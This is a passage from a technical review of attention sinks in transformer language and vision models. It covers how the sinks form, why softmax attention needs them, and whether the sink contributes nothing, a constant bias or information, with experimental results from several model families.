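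In the third layer of Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the largest entry of the first token's normalised vector was 263 times the average entry. The other entries, about 4,000 of them, must still make up at least 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, so the key is nearly, but not exactly, constant. Peng and colleagues tested this stability on 1,024 texts in Llama-3.1-8B, again without a start token. After two layers, the first position's vector pointed in almost the same direction in every text, whichever word came first. The value vector is computed from the same normalised vector, so it should be stable too.

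A constant key attracts attention only if the queries of other tokens align with it. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, show that this is easy if all other tokens point away from the sink. Write $z_0$ for the sink's normalised vector and $z_i$ and $z_j$ for those of two other tokens, and suppose $z_0^\top z_i$ and $z_0^\top z_j$ are both negative. A head with $W_Q^\top W_K = -z_0 z_0^\top$ then gives

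$$z_j^\top W_Q^\top W_K z_0 = -(z_j^\top z_0)\,\|z_0\|^2 > 0, \qquad z_j^\top W_Q^\top W_K z_i = -(z_j^\top z_0)(z_0^\top z_i) < 0 .$$

Every token therefore attends more to the sink than to any other token. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, Súkeník and colleagues found no token with a positive cosine similarity to the start token, across 50 sequences from four datasets. In Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that almost every token gave the sink a positive score in the heads whose query matrix aligned best with the sink's key. These correlational results show that the geometry suits sinks, but not that training produced it for that purpose.

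The causal mask makes the first token different from the others at the start, but the model has to learn the rest of the circuit. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters and counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30 per cent of their attention weight. With a start token, the share of such heads rose from 36 per cent after 20 billion training tokens to 77 per cent after 100 billion. Without one, it rose from 10 to 80 per cent.

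### Different circuits in different models

In Qwen3-4B, the same kind of amplification occurs later, in layer 7, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The normalisation before that layer's MLP enlarges the first token's vector more than the others, and the MLP then enlarges it far more. Sinks appear in the next layer. This model has no start token, yet the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for different inputs once the massive activation has formed. The paper explains the amplification within layer 7 but, unlike the work on Llama models, doesn't trace the first token's initial difference back to the causal mask.

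To test the link with sinks, Shi and colleagues took the first token's input to each later attention layer and zeroed the coordinates that the normalisation amplifies most. This weakened the sink but did not remove it. They conclude that sinks result from massive activations and are not an artefact of the softmax. The two explanations are compatible, though, since the softmax could be what leads a model to develop the massive activations that produce sinks. When Li and colleagues trained small models with attention weights that didn't have to sum to one, both the extreme coordinates and the sinks largely disappeared.

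The first token's identity matters much more in some models than in others. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token from Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell only from 94 to 89 per cent, and only the first two layers lost sinks. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87 to 2 per cent. They attribute this to Mistral's training with a sliding window, in which later tokens cannot attend to the first position and so the model never learns to build a sink from position alone, but they did not test this by training a model with and without the window. Mistral also predicted short texts slightly better without the start token (its loss fell from 2.44 to 2.39), whereas Llama-3.1-8B did worse. A missing sink is evidently not always as harmful as the cache experiments might suggest.

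GPT-2 forms its attention sink in yet another way. It adds a learned positional vector to each token at the input, so it can identify the first one without the causal mask. Its queries also include a learned bias, $q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q$. The score therefore contains the term $b_Q^\top W_K x_j$, which shifts token $j$'s score by the same amount whichever token is attending to it. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) found that this term is unusually large for the first token. The first layer's MLP turns the first positional vector into one with three very large coordinates, and the key matrices map these onto the direction of the query bias.

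They tested each part of this circuit by changing it while the model ran. The table shows the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of 40-token texts to the first token, across most of the model's deeper layers.

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
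| Swap the MLP-processed positional signals of the first token and another | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw positional vectors at the same point instead | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The position of the first token and the MLP's processing of that position clearly matter, while the word itself has almost no effect. Removing the query bias still leaves 45 per cent of the original weight, so other components must also contribute. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks can form without any one of these parts. Many models with sinks have no query bias, and earlier researchers found sinks in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without positional encodings. So there is no single sink circuit that could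 be removed from every model. The variety also suggests that sinks arise in training for some common reason, but experiments on finished circuits cannot identify it.

### A destination for unused attention

Heads may attend to the first token because a sink lets them switch off. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token, which has the shortest value vector in the paper's example. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) turns this behaviour into an artificial task and proves that softmax attention can perform it only with a sink.

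Each input begins with a start token, followed by ordinary tokens and a single trigger token at a random position. Fixed markers distinguish the three types. Ordinary tokens and the trigger also carry random content from a continuous distribution with bounded density, but the start token does not. At the trigger, the model must return the average of all the tokens so far except the start token, and at every other position it must return zero. The loss is the largest error at any position on any possible input.

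The main theorem concerns a model consisting of one softmax attention layer. For any $\epsilon, \delta > 0$, there is a loss threshold below which the model must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, give the start token a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ at every position other than the trigger.

The proof begins with very short inputs. The start token can attend only to itself and must return zero, so the contribution from its value vector must be close to zero. An ordinary token in second place can attend only to the start token and itself, and it must also return zero, so its weight on itself times its own value vector must be nearly zero. Adding one more ordinary token shows that the same holds when an ordinary token attends to another ordinary token. These contributions can't be large and cancel each other, because the short inputs force each one to vanish separately.

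In longer inputs, extra tokens can only lower these weights, since they add terms to the softmax's denominator. So if an ordinary token keeps a substantial weight in a long input, it must have at least that much in a short one, and its value vector must be nearly zero. But the head needs those same value vectors at the trigger. If two such tokens with different content, $z$ and $z'$, are placed in turn between the start token and the trigger, the correct answers differ by $\tfrac{1}{2}(z-z')$. Since both value vectors are nearly zero, the head can write little more than a multiple of the trigger's value vector in either case. If $z-z'$ has a component outside that direction, at least one answer must be wrong. A low loss is therefore possible only if the weight goes to the start token.

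For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only the weaker result that at least one layer must have a sink at one or more ordinary positions, and the proof doesn't identify the layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, some heads had strong sinks and at least one gave the start token almost no weight. The result also depends on normalisation. ReLU attention, whose weights need not sum to one, can solve the task exactly without giving the start token any weight.

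Súkeník and colleagues object that the proof only works if any pair of tokens that can occur in a text can also occur immediately after the start token. This is a strong assumption for language, where position and earlier words limit what can appear. They prove a similar result without it, for a head that must return zero for some tokens and copy an earlier token for others. They assume that the start token contributes zero, that the tokens in each sequence are either linearly independent or all on one side of a plane through the origin, and that the outputs span as many dimensions as the inputs.

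Under either geometric condition, no weighted average of ordinary tokens is zero. Under the condition on dimensions, the value and output matrices must preserve every direction that the head may later have to copy, so they can't turn a non-zero average into zero. The head can therefore write exactly zero only by attending fully to the start token. Measurements in pretrained models suggest that the conditions often hold. Both results are proofs about tasks that require a zero output, so they don't show how many heads in a language model need to write zero.

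### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose a different benefit, which is that sinks limit how much attention layers blend tokens together. Repeated blending across layers can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model loses information about individual words. A sink draws weight away from the other tokens, so they blend less.

They support the idea with a bound on how much a small change to token $i$ at the input can affect token $j$ after $L$ layers:

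$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths}} \bar A^{(1)}\,\bar A^{(2)} \cdots \bar A^{(L)} .$$

The sum runs over every route from token $i$ to token $j$, with one step per layer. Each factor $\bar A$ adds up the heads' weights for one step, plus a term for the residual connection if the route stays at the same token. $C$ bounds how much a layer can magnify a change. If a route moves to a different token in each of three layers, with a weight of 0.5 at each step, the product is 0.125. If sinks absorb 90 per cent of that weight in every layer, each factor falls to 0.05 and the product to 0.000125, a thousandth of what it was. But the formula gives only an upper bound, so the actual effect may not shrink by as much.

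Barbero and colleagues also changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. When they removed the start token, the change spread much further and the attention maps became smoother. This supports the claim that the sink limits mixing in a trained model. However, removing the token also removes whatever its value vectors contributed, so some of the difference may have another cause. The experiment also doesn't show that sinks formed because they limit mixing. If they did, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues report both patterns. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, about 80 per cent of heads form strong sinks. These correlations could also have other explanations.

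Mixing tokens more can make them more alike or keep them further apart, depending on what the value and output matrices do to the features that distinguish a token from the average. Súkeník and colleagues show this by comparing two extremes, one in which each token attends only to itself and one in which it attends equally to all visible tokens. Spreading attention out makes tokens more alike if the matrices reinforce those features, because the reinforcement is lost, but it can keep tokens further apart if the matrices partly cancel them. In pretrained models, roughly half the heads met the first condition and few met the second, so over-mixing is a real risk in practice, though not a mathematical necessity.

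If sinks are useful, models that form them sooner might perform better. The training runs that Peng and colleagues cite as evidence don't consistently support this, because a higher share of sink heads doesn't always go with better benchmark scores. At one learning rate, a modified training loss lowered the share from 54 to 51 per cent while raising the average score from 52.3 to 53.9. Among the three unmodified models, the one with the fewest sinks had the highest score. A model with an added gate and almost no sinks also scored better than the standard one.

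### When a diagonal pattern can serve instead

A head can also prevent tokens from mixing by having each token attend only to itself, which produces a diagonal line in the attention map. The head still changes each token in a way that depends on its content. Súkeník and colleagues call this a soft switch, as opposed to the hard switch that writes zero. At least 40 per cent of the weight lies on the diagonal in 6 per cent of heads in GPT-2 medium, 0.6 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5 per cent in Gemma 7B.

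Sinks may be more common because they need smaller weights. Training usually penalises large weights, and for the product of the query and key matrices the relevant penalty is the sum of its singular values, the strengths of its independent directions. Suppose a text has $n$ tokens with perpendicular vectors of length one, and each token's score for its target must be $\kappa$ higher than its scores for the others. A sink needs a matrix with one singular value of $\kappa\sqrt{n}$, because every token has the same target. A diagonal pattern needs $n$ singular values of $\kappa$, because the head must distinguish every token from the others. For 100 tokens, the penalty is $10\kappa$ for the sink and $100\kappa$ for the diagonal pattern.

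A sink has less of an advantage when the change that a diagonal head makes to each token is useful, because the MLP then has to make that change instead, which has its own cost. Súkeník and colleagues analysed a task in which some tokens must copy their predecessor and others must be doubled. They prove that, for suitable positional vectors, a sink's cost can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the text's length, while a diagonal pattern's cost grows in proportion to the length. When they trained single blocks on texts longer than 100 tokens, the sink's cost grew roughly as the length to the power 0.09 and the diagonal's as the length to the power 0.94.

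In a more general task, Súkeník and colleagues prove that a sink is more efficient when tokens form groups whose members differ only slightly but in many directions, because a diagonal head must separate these near-identical tokens. A diagonal pattern is more competitive when tokens are easy to tell apart and the MLP would otherwise have to do extra work to make the same change. The theory does not yet establish exactly when the diagonal pattern becomes more efficient, because the argument needs a lower bound on what a sink requires, which they have only conjectured.

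## Does attending to a sink write nothing, or the same vector each time?

A head that puts nearly all its weight on a sink writes almost nothing if the sink's value vector is close to zero, which makes the head a no-op. If the vector is longer and the same in every text, the head writes nearly the same output each time and acts as an implicit bias. If the vector is long but varies with the text, the sink passes information about the text to every token that attends to it. Fesser and colleagues use "broadcast" for both constant and informative vectors, so we can call the informative kind an input-specific broadcast.

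All of these cases produce the same vertical stripe in an attention map. Researchers tell them apart by changing the sink's value vector while keeping the attention weights fixed, and seeing how much the model's output changes.

| Reading | Set the sink's value vector to zero | Swap in a sink's value vector from another text | Swap in an ordinary token's value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | Little change | Little change | Large change |
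| Implicit bias | Large change | Little change | Large change |
| Input-specific broadcast | Large change | Large change, towards the other text's result | Large change |

### What each reading predicts

If attending to the sink is a no-op, the head writes almost nothing while giving the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight. By the bound introduced earlier, the sink's value vector must then be short compared with the longest value vector, whose length is $V_{\max}$.

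The bound is only informative when the sink has most of the weight. In a head that writes exactly zero, the sink's value vector can be at most 1 per cent of $V_{\max}$ in length if the sink has 99 per cent of the weight, and 11 per cent if it has 90 per cent. If the sink has half the weight, the limit is $V_{\max}$ itself, so its value vector could be as long as any other. When Fesser and colleagues count sinks in vision transformers that they trained, they accept any position to which at least 90 per cent of tokens give at least half their weight. At that threshold the bound barely constrains the value vector, so one has to measure it.

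For a broadcast, they predict a pattern in the outputs of all the tokens together. Let $O$ be the matrix whose rows are the head's outputs for each token, and let $a_s$ be the column of weights that the tokens give to the sink. Then

$$O = a_s v_s^\top + E,$$

where each row of $E$ has length at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. Every row of $a_s v_s^\top$ is a multiple of $v_s$, so this matrix has rank one. To measure how close a real output comes to this, they use the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals one when all the outputs lie along a single direction and rises as they spread over more directions.

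The rank-one result requires $v_s$ to be long compared with $\epsilon V_{\max}$. If the sink's value vector is nearly zero, the remainder $E$ makes up most of the output and can have a high rank. The result also concerns one text at a time. Within a text, the length of the value vector and the stable rank can together distinguish a no-op from a broadcast. Distinguishing an implicit bias from an input-specific broadcast requires a comparison across texts, because a constant vector and an informative one both give a stable rank near one.

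If a head adds exactly the same vector to every token, the tokens' average shifts but the differences between them don't change, so this does not by itself make them more alike.

### Two tasks with known answers

Fesser and colleagues checked these signatures on small models that had to learn one behaviour or the other. In a variant of their no-op task, a single head processed sequences of 32 random vectors. For some tokens it had to add nothing, and for the rest it had to cancel the token's own vector. The first position held a dedicated token with fixed content. After training, tokens that needed no update put 99.3 per cent of their attention weight on the dedicated token, while the others put 1.2 per cent there. The dedicated token's value vector, after the output matrix, had length 0.063, against an average of 7.87 for ordinary tokens.

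The trained model's mean squared error was 0.0187, and setting the sink's value vector to zero did not change it. Replacing that vector with an ordinary value vector raised the error to 0.500, so the attention weights could transmit a large vector. Removing the sink and rescaling the other weights raised the error to 0.144. Swapping in the sink's value vector from another sequence also had no effect, but this was guaranteed because the dedicated token was identical in every sequence.

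Sinks formed even when the task did not require an output of exactly zero. In a series of runs on the original version of the task, Fesser and colleagues required the head to shrink its output for some tokens instead of suppressing it completely. The sinks were stronger when the task required more shrinking.

In the broadcast task mentioned earlier, a model with two attention layers adds a rotated copy of one token's vector to every position. This source token was whichever one had the largest component along a fixed direction, so the sink moved from sequence to sequence. In the model that Fesser and colleagues intervened on, the source received 93 per cent of the attention weight in the first layer and 97 per cent in the second.

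Both layers had an equally conspicuous sink, but only the second layer's sink carried the information the task required. When the researchers swapped in the source's value vector from another sequence at the second layer, the output moved towards the correct answer for that other source, and the error against that answer fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Swapping in an ordinary token's value vector from the other sequence changed the output by about as much but raised the error to 2.12. Swapping in the source's value vector at the first layer lowered the error only to 1.87.

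Setting the value vector to zero misleadingly made the first layer look more important, because it raised the error on the original task from 0.05 to 4.37 at that layer and to 3.07 at the second. Zeroing shows that later computation depends on something in the vector, but a swap can show what the vector carries. Which layer does the broadcasting also depends on the training run, since it was the first layer in another model that Fesser and colleagues use for illustration.

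### Constant broadcasts in vision transformers

In a small model, the task determines what the sink must do. Fesser and colleagues also examined sinks in an ordinary trained model, DINOv2-Giant, a large vision transformer that Meta trained without labels, and found two groups. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens. A second group, in the deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank near one.

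They then intervened on the sinks in pretrained vision transformers and measured how much the final representations of the image patches changed. Sinks with short value vectors behaved as no-ops. Replacing such a sink's value vector with zeros, the head's average sink value, or a sink's value from another image had little effect, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector was much more disruptive.

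As described earlier, zeroing the values of sinks with long value vectors mattered, but replacing them with a sink's value from another image or with the head's average sink value had much less effect. By the criteria in the table above, these sinks are implicit biases. The small broadcast model had learned to transmit specific content, yet the same diagnostics, a long value vector and a stable rank near one, picked out sinks in trained models that mostly transmit a constant. Fesser and colleagues describe the shared vector as largely independent of the image for the heads they tested.

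The two groups don't cover every sink. One standard vision transformer trained for the study had an average of 0.45 sinks per image. Of these, 0.25 per image had a value vector at most a fifth as long as the others in the head, and 0.09 per image had one at least half as long. The remaining 0.11 per image, about a quarter of the sinks, fell in between.

Sun and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that some vision transformers process alongside the image patches. Earlier researchers had proposed that registers collect information about the image as a whole. Sun and colleagues replaced every register's vector, at the output of every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. In four DINOv2 models of different sizes, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points, and in the largest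 it stayed at 87.0 per cent. The replacement makes the registers' keys and value vectors constant after the first layer, so the registers did not need to carry information specific to the image for this task. The result might differ for a task that depends on finer detail.

### Short value vectors with large weights

In language models, the sink's value vector is usually short. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared its length with that of the typical value vector in the same head, across five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. The median ratio for each model was between 0.05 and 0.30. They describe this as 3 to 10 times shorter, although a ratio of 0.05 would mean 20 times.

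This seems to favour the no-op reading, but a short value vector can still make up most of what a head writes if its weight is large enough. Suppose that the ordinary value vectors all have length $C$ and the sink's has length $\lambda C$. The sink contributes a vector of length $A_s\lambda C$, and all the other positions together can contribute at most $(1-A_s)C$. The sink contribution is therefore certain to be the larger part when

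$$A_s > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

To dominate the output, the sink needs 77 per cent of the weight when the ratio $\lambda$ is 0.3, 91 per cent when it is 0.1, and 95 per cent when it is 0.05. Weights this high are common in heads with strong sinks. The other contributions partly cancel one another, so the sink can dominate at lower weights too.

Mudarisov and colleagues measured how often a sink is the largest single contributor. For each token, they found the position with the largest product of attention weight and value length, then classified each head by which position this was most often. It was the sink in about 51 per cent of heads in Gemma-7B and 60 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In the other three models, the largest group of heads was the one where it was usually neither the sink nor the current token. In LLaMA-2-7B, this group made up about 70 per cent of heads, and the sink was the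 usual top contributor in at most a quarter. The share of heads in which the sink contributes most therefore differs a good deal between these models, even though they all have short sink values.

Whether such a contribution counts as "almost nothing" also depends on the comparison. Mudarisov and colleagues found a median cosine of about 0.1 between the value vectors of ordinary tokens in the LLaMA and Mistral models. If a head spreads its weight evenly over 100 vectors of length one with pairwise cosines of 0.1, its output has length

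$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100} + \tfrac{99}{100}\times 0.1} \approx 0.33 .$$

A head that gives nearly all its weight to a sink with a value vector of length 0.1 writes about a third as much as this, even though that vector is only a tenth as long as the others.

Small constants can also add up across the heads of a layer. If 32 heads each write a fixed vector of length 0.1 and these vectors are perpendicular after the output matrices, their sum is a fixed vector of length 0.57. So a sink could be close to a no-op in every head and still give the layer a noticeable bias. Mudarisov and colleagues report the lengths of value vectors before the output matrix, which may stretch some directions and shrink others, so we can't tell from those lengths how large the sum is.

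The sink's value vector also has an unusual direction. Its median cosine with other tokens' value vectors was between about −0.1 and −0.2, whereas ordinary tokens' value vectors had positive cosines with one another, about 0.1 in LLaMA and Mistral and 0.4 in Gemma. Mudarisov and colleagues suggest that the sink subtracts something from the direction in which ordinary tokens contribute, and so is not a pure no-op. However, these cosines correspond to angles of about 96 to 102 degrees, so the sink's value vector is closer to perpendicular to any one ordinary value vector than to opposite it. Most of its length must therefore have some effect other than this subtraction, or no effect. Mudarisov and colleagues did not change the vector's direction to test whether the model relies on the subtraction.

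### How constant is the sink contribution?

An implicit bias has to be the same in every text. In the earlier LLaMA2-7B example, Sun and colleagues split the attention output into a sink part and a remainder, and the sink part was nearly identical for all tokens of one sentence pair. They repeated this with four other short inputs at layers 3, 15 and 30. Within each layer, the sink part looked much the same for every text.

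The likely reason is that massive activations dominate the sink token's normalised vector (see the previous section) and vary little between texts. Across 100 longer texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, which gives a deviation share of 0.003. In LLaMA2-13B, the mean was −1,278 and the standard deviation was 15, which gives a share of about 0.0001.

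Sun and colleagues ran these experiments without a special start token, so the first position held a different word in each text. A shared start token would have partly guaranteed the result. The first token attends only to itself, so if it is the same in every text, its vector in every layer and its value vector in every head are also identical across texts. The sink contribution $A_{is}v_s$ can then vary only through the weight $A_{is}$. Finding similar contributions even when the first word changes is stronger evidence that the model has erased the word's identity.

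大橋 (Ohashi), 木谷 and colleagues (2026) measure how constant the sink contribution is, then test whether models need it to vary. Their paper, *注意機構における Attention Sink のバイアス項的解釈* (roughly "Interpreting attention sinks as bias terms"), is a conference paper from Japan that was published without peer review. They study five language models with seven to eight billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B have explicit bias terms in their attention layers, while Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B do not.

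They work with the output of a whole attention layer, after the output matrices, and split it into the part that comes from the first token, the part that comes from all other tokens, and the explicit bias if there is one:

$$y_i = u_{\text{sink},i} + u_{\text{others},i} + b .$$

Here $u_{\text{sink},i}$ is the sum of the sink contributions of all the heads in the layer to token $i$. On 100 web texts of 512 tokens each, they took three measurements:

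$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|u_{\text{sink}}\|}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u_{\text{others}}\|}, \qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|u_{\text{sink}}-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u_{\text{sink}}\|^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average sink contribution for the layer and $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix formed by stacking the sink contributions from all positions in all texts.

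The first ratio compares the length of a single token's contribution with that of the other tokens combined. It was between 0.2 and 0.5 in almost all layers of all five models, which fits the point that short contributions from individual heads can add up.

The singular values show whether the contributions share a direction. Their ratio, the reciprocal of the stable rank that Fesser and colleagues use, exceeded 0.8 in many layers, so the stable rank was below 1.25. A high ratio would be trivial for one head and one text, because every sink contribution is a multiple of the same value vector. But a layer sums many heads, each with its own value vector and changing weights, so its sink contributions could have spread over as many directions as there are heads. They stayed close to one direction, while the other tokens' contributions were clearly more spread out.

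The last measure, the deviation share across positions and texts together, was between about 0.01 and 0.1 for the sink contribution and close to 1 for the contributions of other tokens. In a single head with a constant value vector, the sink's share would mean that the standard deviation of its weight is 10 to 33 per cent of the average weight. So the weights vary, but not enough to make the sink contribution very different from one token to the next.

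### Replacing the sink contribution with a constant

大橋 and colleagues then intervened on the running models with a method they call Static Sink Patching. At every position in a chosen set of layers, they subtracted the actual sink contribution and added the average for that layer:

$$y_i^{\text{new}} = y_i - u_{\text{sink},i} + \mu .$$

This is a mean ablation of the sink contribution. For comparison, they also deleted the contribution without replacing it. If the contribution is a no-op, neither change should matter. If it is an implicit bias, deleting it should harm the model but replacing it with a constant should not. They computed the averages on one set of texts and measured perplexity on 100 others.

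The table gives the rise in perplexity, first for the constant replacement and then for the deletion. The early layers are the first 30 per cent of layers, the middle layers the next 40 per cent, and the late layers the last 30 per cent.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Original perplexity | 6.94 | 7.00 | 10.44 | 11.25 | 11.81 |
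| Rise, all layers | 0.16 / 2.38 | 0.28 / 1.75 | 7.31 / 4.94 | 2.31 / 1.31 | 6.81 / 58.19 |
| Rise, early layers | 0.06 / 1.19 | 0.28 / 0.75 | 6.19 / 4.75 | 1.69 / 1.13 | 10.56 / 12.44 |
| Rise, middle layers | 0.00 / 0.56 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 0.63 | 0.19 / 0.56 | 1.38 / 93.19 |
| Rise, late layers | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.00 / 2.13 | 1.31 / 1.31 | 0.19 / 0.38 |

The implicit-bias reading fits the results for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B well. Deleting the sink contribution in every layer raised perplexity by 34 and 25 per cent respectively, while replacing it with a constant raised perplexity by only 2 and 4 per cent. The contribution mattered, but it hardly had to vary with the text or the position. The entries of 0.00 may not be exact, because all the published figures are consistent with a 16-bit number format that rounds perplexities to steps of about 0.03 near 7 and 0.06 near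 11.

The other models are harder to interpret. 大橋 and colleagues suggest that when a model has explicit biases, these may supply the constant part, leaving the sink contribution free to vary. This would explain why replacing Pythia's sink contribution with a constant raised perplexity by 6.81. But deleting the contribution raised perplexity by 58.19, so the constant prevented 88 per cent of the increase, compared with 93 per cent in Mistral and 84 per cent in Llama-2. Pythia's sink contribution evidently contains a large and important constant part even though the model has explicit biases. The part that varies also matters more than it does in Llama-2 or Mistral.

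Changes in perplexity do not simply add across layers either. Deleting the contribution only in Pythia's middle layers gave a perplexity of 93.19, worse than the 58.19 from deleting it in every layer, perhaps because the layers compensate for one another or depend on a consistent signal. The share of damage prevented is therefore only a rough guide.

Qwen3-8B is a clearer exception to the proposed explanation. It has no explicit biases in attention, yet the constant caused a larger rise (7.31) than deletion did (4.94). The constant was worse only in the early layers, where the rises were 6.19 and 4.75. In the middle and late layers, the constant caused no measurable loss while deletion did, as the implicit-bias reading predicts. In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the constant was also no better than deletion in the late layers, where both rises were 1.31.

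It is surprising that replacing the sink contribution with its average can do more harm than deleting it. The average of a set of vectors is the constant with the smallest mean squared distance from them, so the replacement should distort the layer's output no more than deletion does, at least on texts like those used to compute the average. If the sink contribution merely varied a lot, the two interventions would be about equally bad. The result for the Qwen models therefore suggests that the average was badly wrong at certain positions or in certain directions that matter a great deal.

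One such position could be the first token. The replacement applies to every position, including the first, where each head gives the sink a weight of one. The sink therefore contributes each head's full value vector there, which can be very different from an average over 512 positions. Replacing that contribution in the early layers changes the first token's residual stream and might interfere with the massive activation that later sinks depend on. Deletion also alters the first token, but in a different way. Repeating the experiment without changing the first position would test this explanation.

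Another possible cause is a missing start token. As the previous section noted, Qwen3-4B has none, and its massive activation forms only in layer 7. If Qwen3-8B is similar, the first position holds an ordinary word during the early layers, and its value vector changes from text to text. Texts given to Llama-2 and Mistral normally begin with a start token, so the value vector there is constant from the first layer on. 大橋 and colleagues treat the first token as a start token throughout, but don't state what came first in the texts they gave to the Qwen models. If the missing token was the cause, putting the same token at the beginning of every text should make Qwen's early layers behave like Llama's. The missing token would not explain why the constant did worse than deletion.

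### A fixed part of a varying output

Even where the sink contribution is nearly constant, the output of the attention layer is not. The other tokens together contribute a vector two to five times as long as the sink's, and that vector varies almost completely. We can estimate the consequences if we treat the ratio of average lengths as a ratio $r$ of root-mean-square lengths, and assume that the other tokens' part averages zero and is uncorrelated with the sink's. If $D_s$ is the deviation share of the sink contribution, the deviation share of the two parts together is

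$$D = \frac{D_s r^2 + 1}{r^2 + 1}.$$

With $D_s = 0.05$, this gives 0.81 for $r = 0.5$ and 0.96 for $r = 0.2$. Making the sink contribution perfectly constant would lower these figures by about 0.01 or less. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, an explicit bias would add to the constant part, so the estimate applies best to models without one.

Successfully replacing one identifiable part of the layer's output with a constant shows that this part can be held constant. It doesn't show that attention writes a fixed vector, because the experiment leaves the larger, variable part of the output untouched.

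### Sinks that mark groups of tokens

Some sinks appear to do more than add a constant. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, propose that a sink can label the tokens that attend to it. In their proposed process, "catch, tag, release", the sink attracts the attention of a group of tokens, the head adds the same vector to each, and later layers use that vector to recognise the group.

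They illustrate it with a model that averages the numbers after a separator. Given 7, 9, a separator, 2 and 4, it should return 3. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$ and the separator as $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is very large. The first attention layer scores a pair of tokens by the dot product of their vectors. For a number $x$ after the separator, the score is $s$ with the separator and $xy+1$ with another number $y$, so nearly all of its attention weight goes to the separator. Causal masking prevents numbers before the separator from attending to it.

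The value matrix in this layer keeps only the second coordinate and reverses its sign, so the separator's value vector is $(0, s)$. After the layer adds its output, 2 and 4 have a second coordinate close to $s-1$, while 7, 9 and the separator have one close to zero. The second layer gives high scores to tokens with a large second coordinate, so the last token splits its weight evenly between 2 and 4 and outputs the average of their first coordinates, 3. As $s$ grows, the result approaches the exact average for any list of numbers.

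Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that tasks like averaging require this mechanism. Their theorem shows only that a model with these particular parameters performs the task, and doesn't rule out a model that does it differently.

The example is still important for the implicit-bias reading, because the separator's value vector is the same in every sequence. What depends on the input is which tokens receive it. If a fraction $p$ of tokens receive a fixed vector $c$ and the rest receive nothing, the average is $pc$ and the mean squared length is $p\|c\|^2$, so the deviation share is

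$$D = 1 - \frac{p^2\|c\|^2}{p\|c\|^2} = 1-p .$$

When half the tokens receive the tag, the share is 0.5. Swapping the sink's value vector between texts would change nothing, so the contribution would look like an implicit bias according to the table at the start of this section. But replacing the contribution with its average at every position would give every token half a tag and erase the difference between tagged and untagged tokens. Ruling out a tag therefore requires checking that the sink's weight is stable across tokens and that its value vector is stable across texts.

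In Microsoft's language model Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head in layer 3 with two sinks. When they projected the head's outputs onto the few directions of greatest variation, the tokens grouped by the sink they attended to. A similar grouping appeared in the input to the MLP in layer 17. Tagging would produce this pattern, but tokens that share a sink also tend to be close together in the text and may resemble one another for that reason. A more direct test would be to swap the two sinks' value vectors and check whether later layers then treat tokens from one group as if they belonged to the other.

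Zhang and colleagues' other evidence comes from pruning, which compresses a model by removing about half its weights. They compared a method called OATS, which preserves certain low-rank parts of the weight matrices, with two methods that don't. In the cases they plotted, the other two methods lost some sinks that OATS kept. The pruned models scored about the same on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, but OATS's lead grew as the number of examples rose to five. They argue that the model needs tags to keep the examples apart. The methods also change many other things in the model, so the difference in scores can't confidently be attributed to sinks.

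Zhang and colleagues regard their account as compatible with the others. They suggest that the first token acts as a bias or a way to switch heads off, while tags come from sinks that appear later in a text, at positions that depend on its content. The experiments on constant contributions are compatible with this division. Static Sink Patching replaces only the first token's contribution, leaving later sinks unchanged. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop is also a sink, and for their additional examples Sun and colleagues plotted only tokens that come after both sinks. Those tokens all receive a similar vector, but tokens before the full stop can't receive its contribution. Later layers could therefore still use the presence or absence of that contribution to distinguish the opening sentence from the rest of the text.

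## When does a head with a sink respond to its input?

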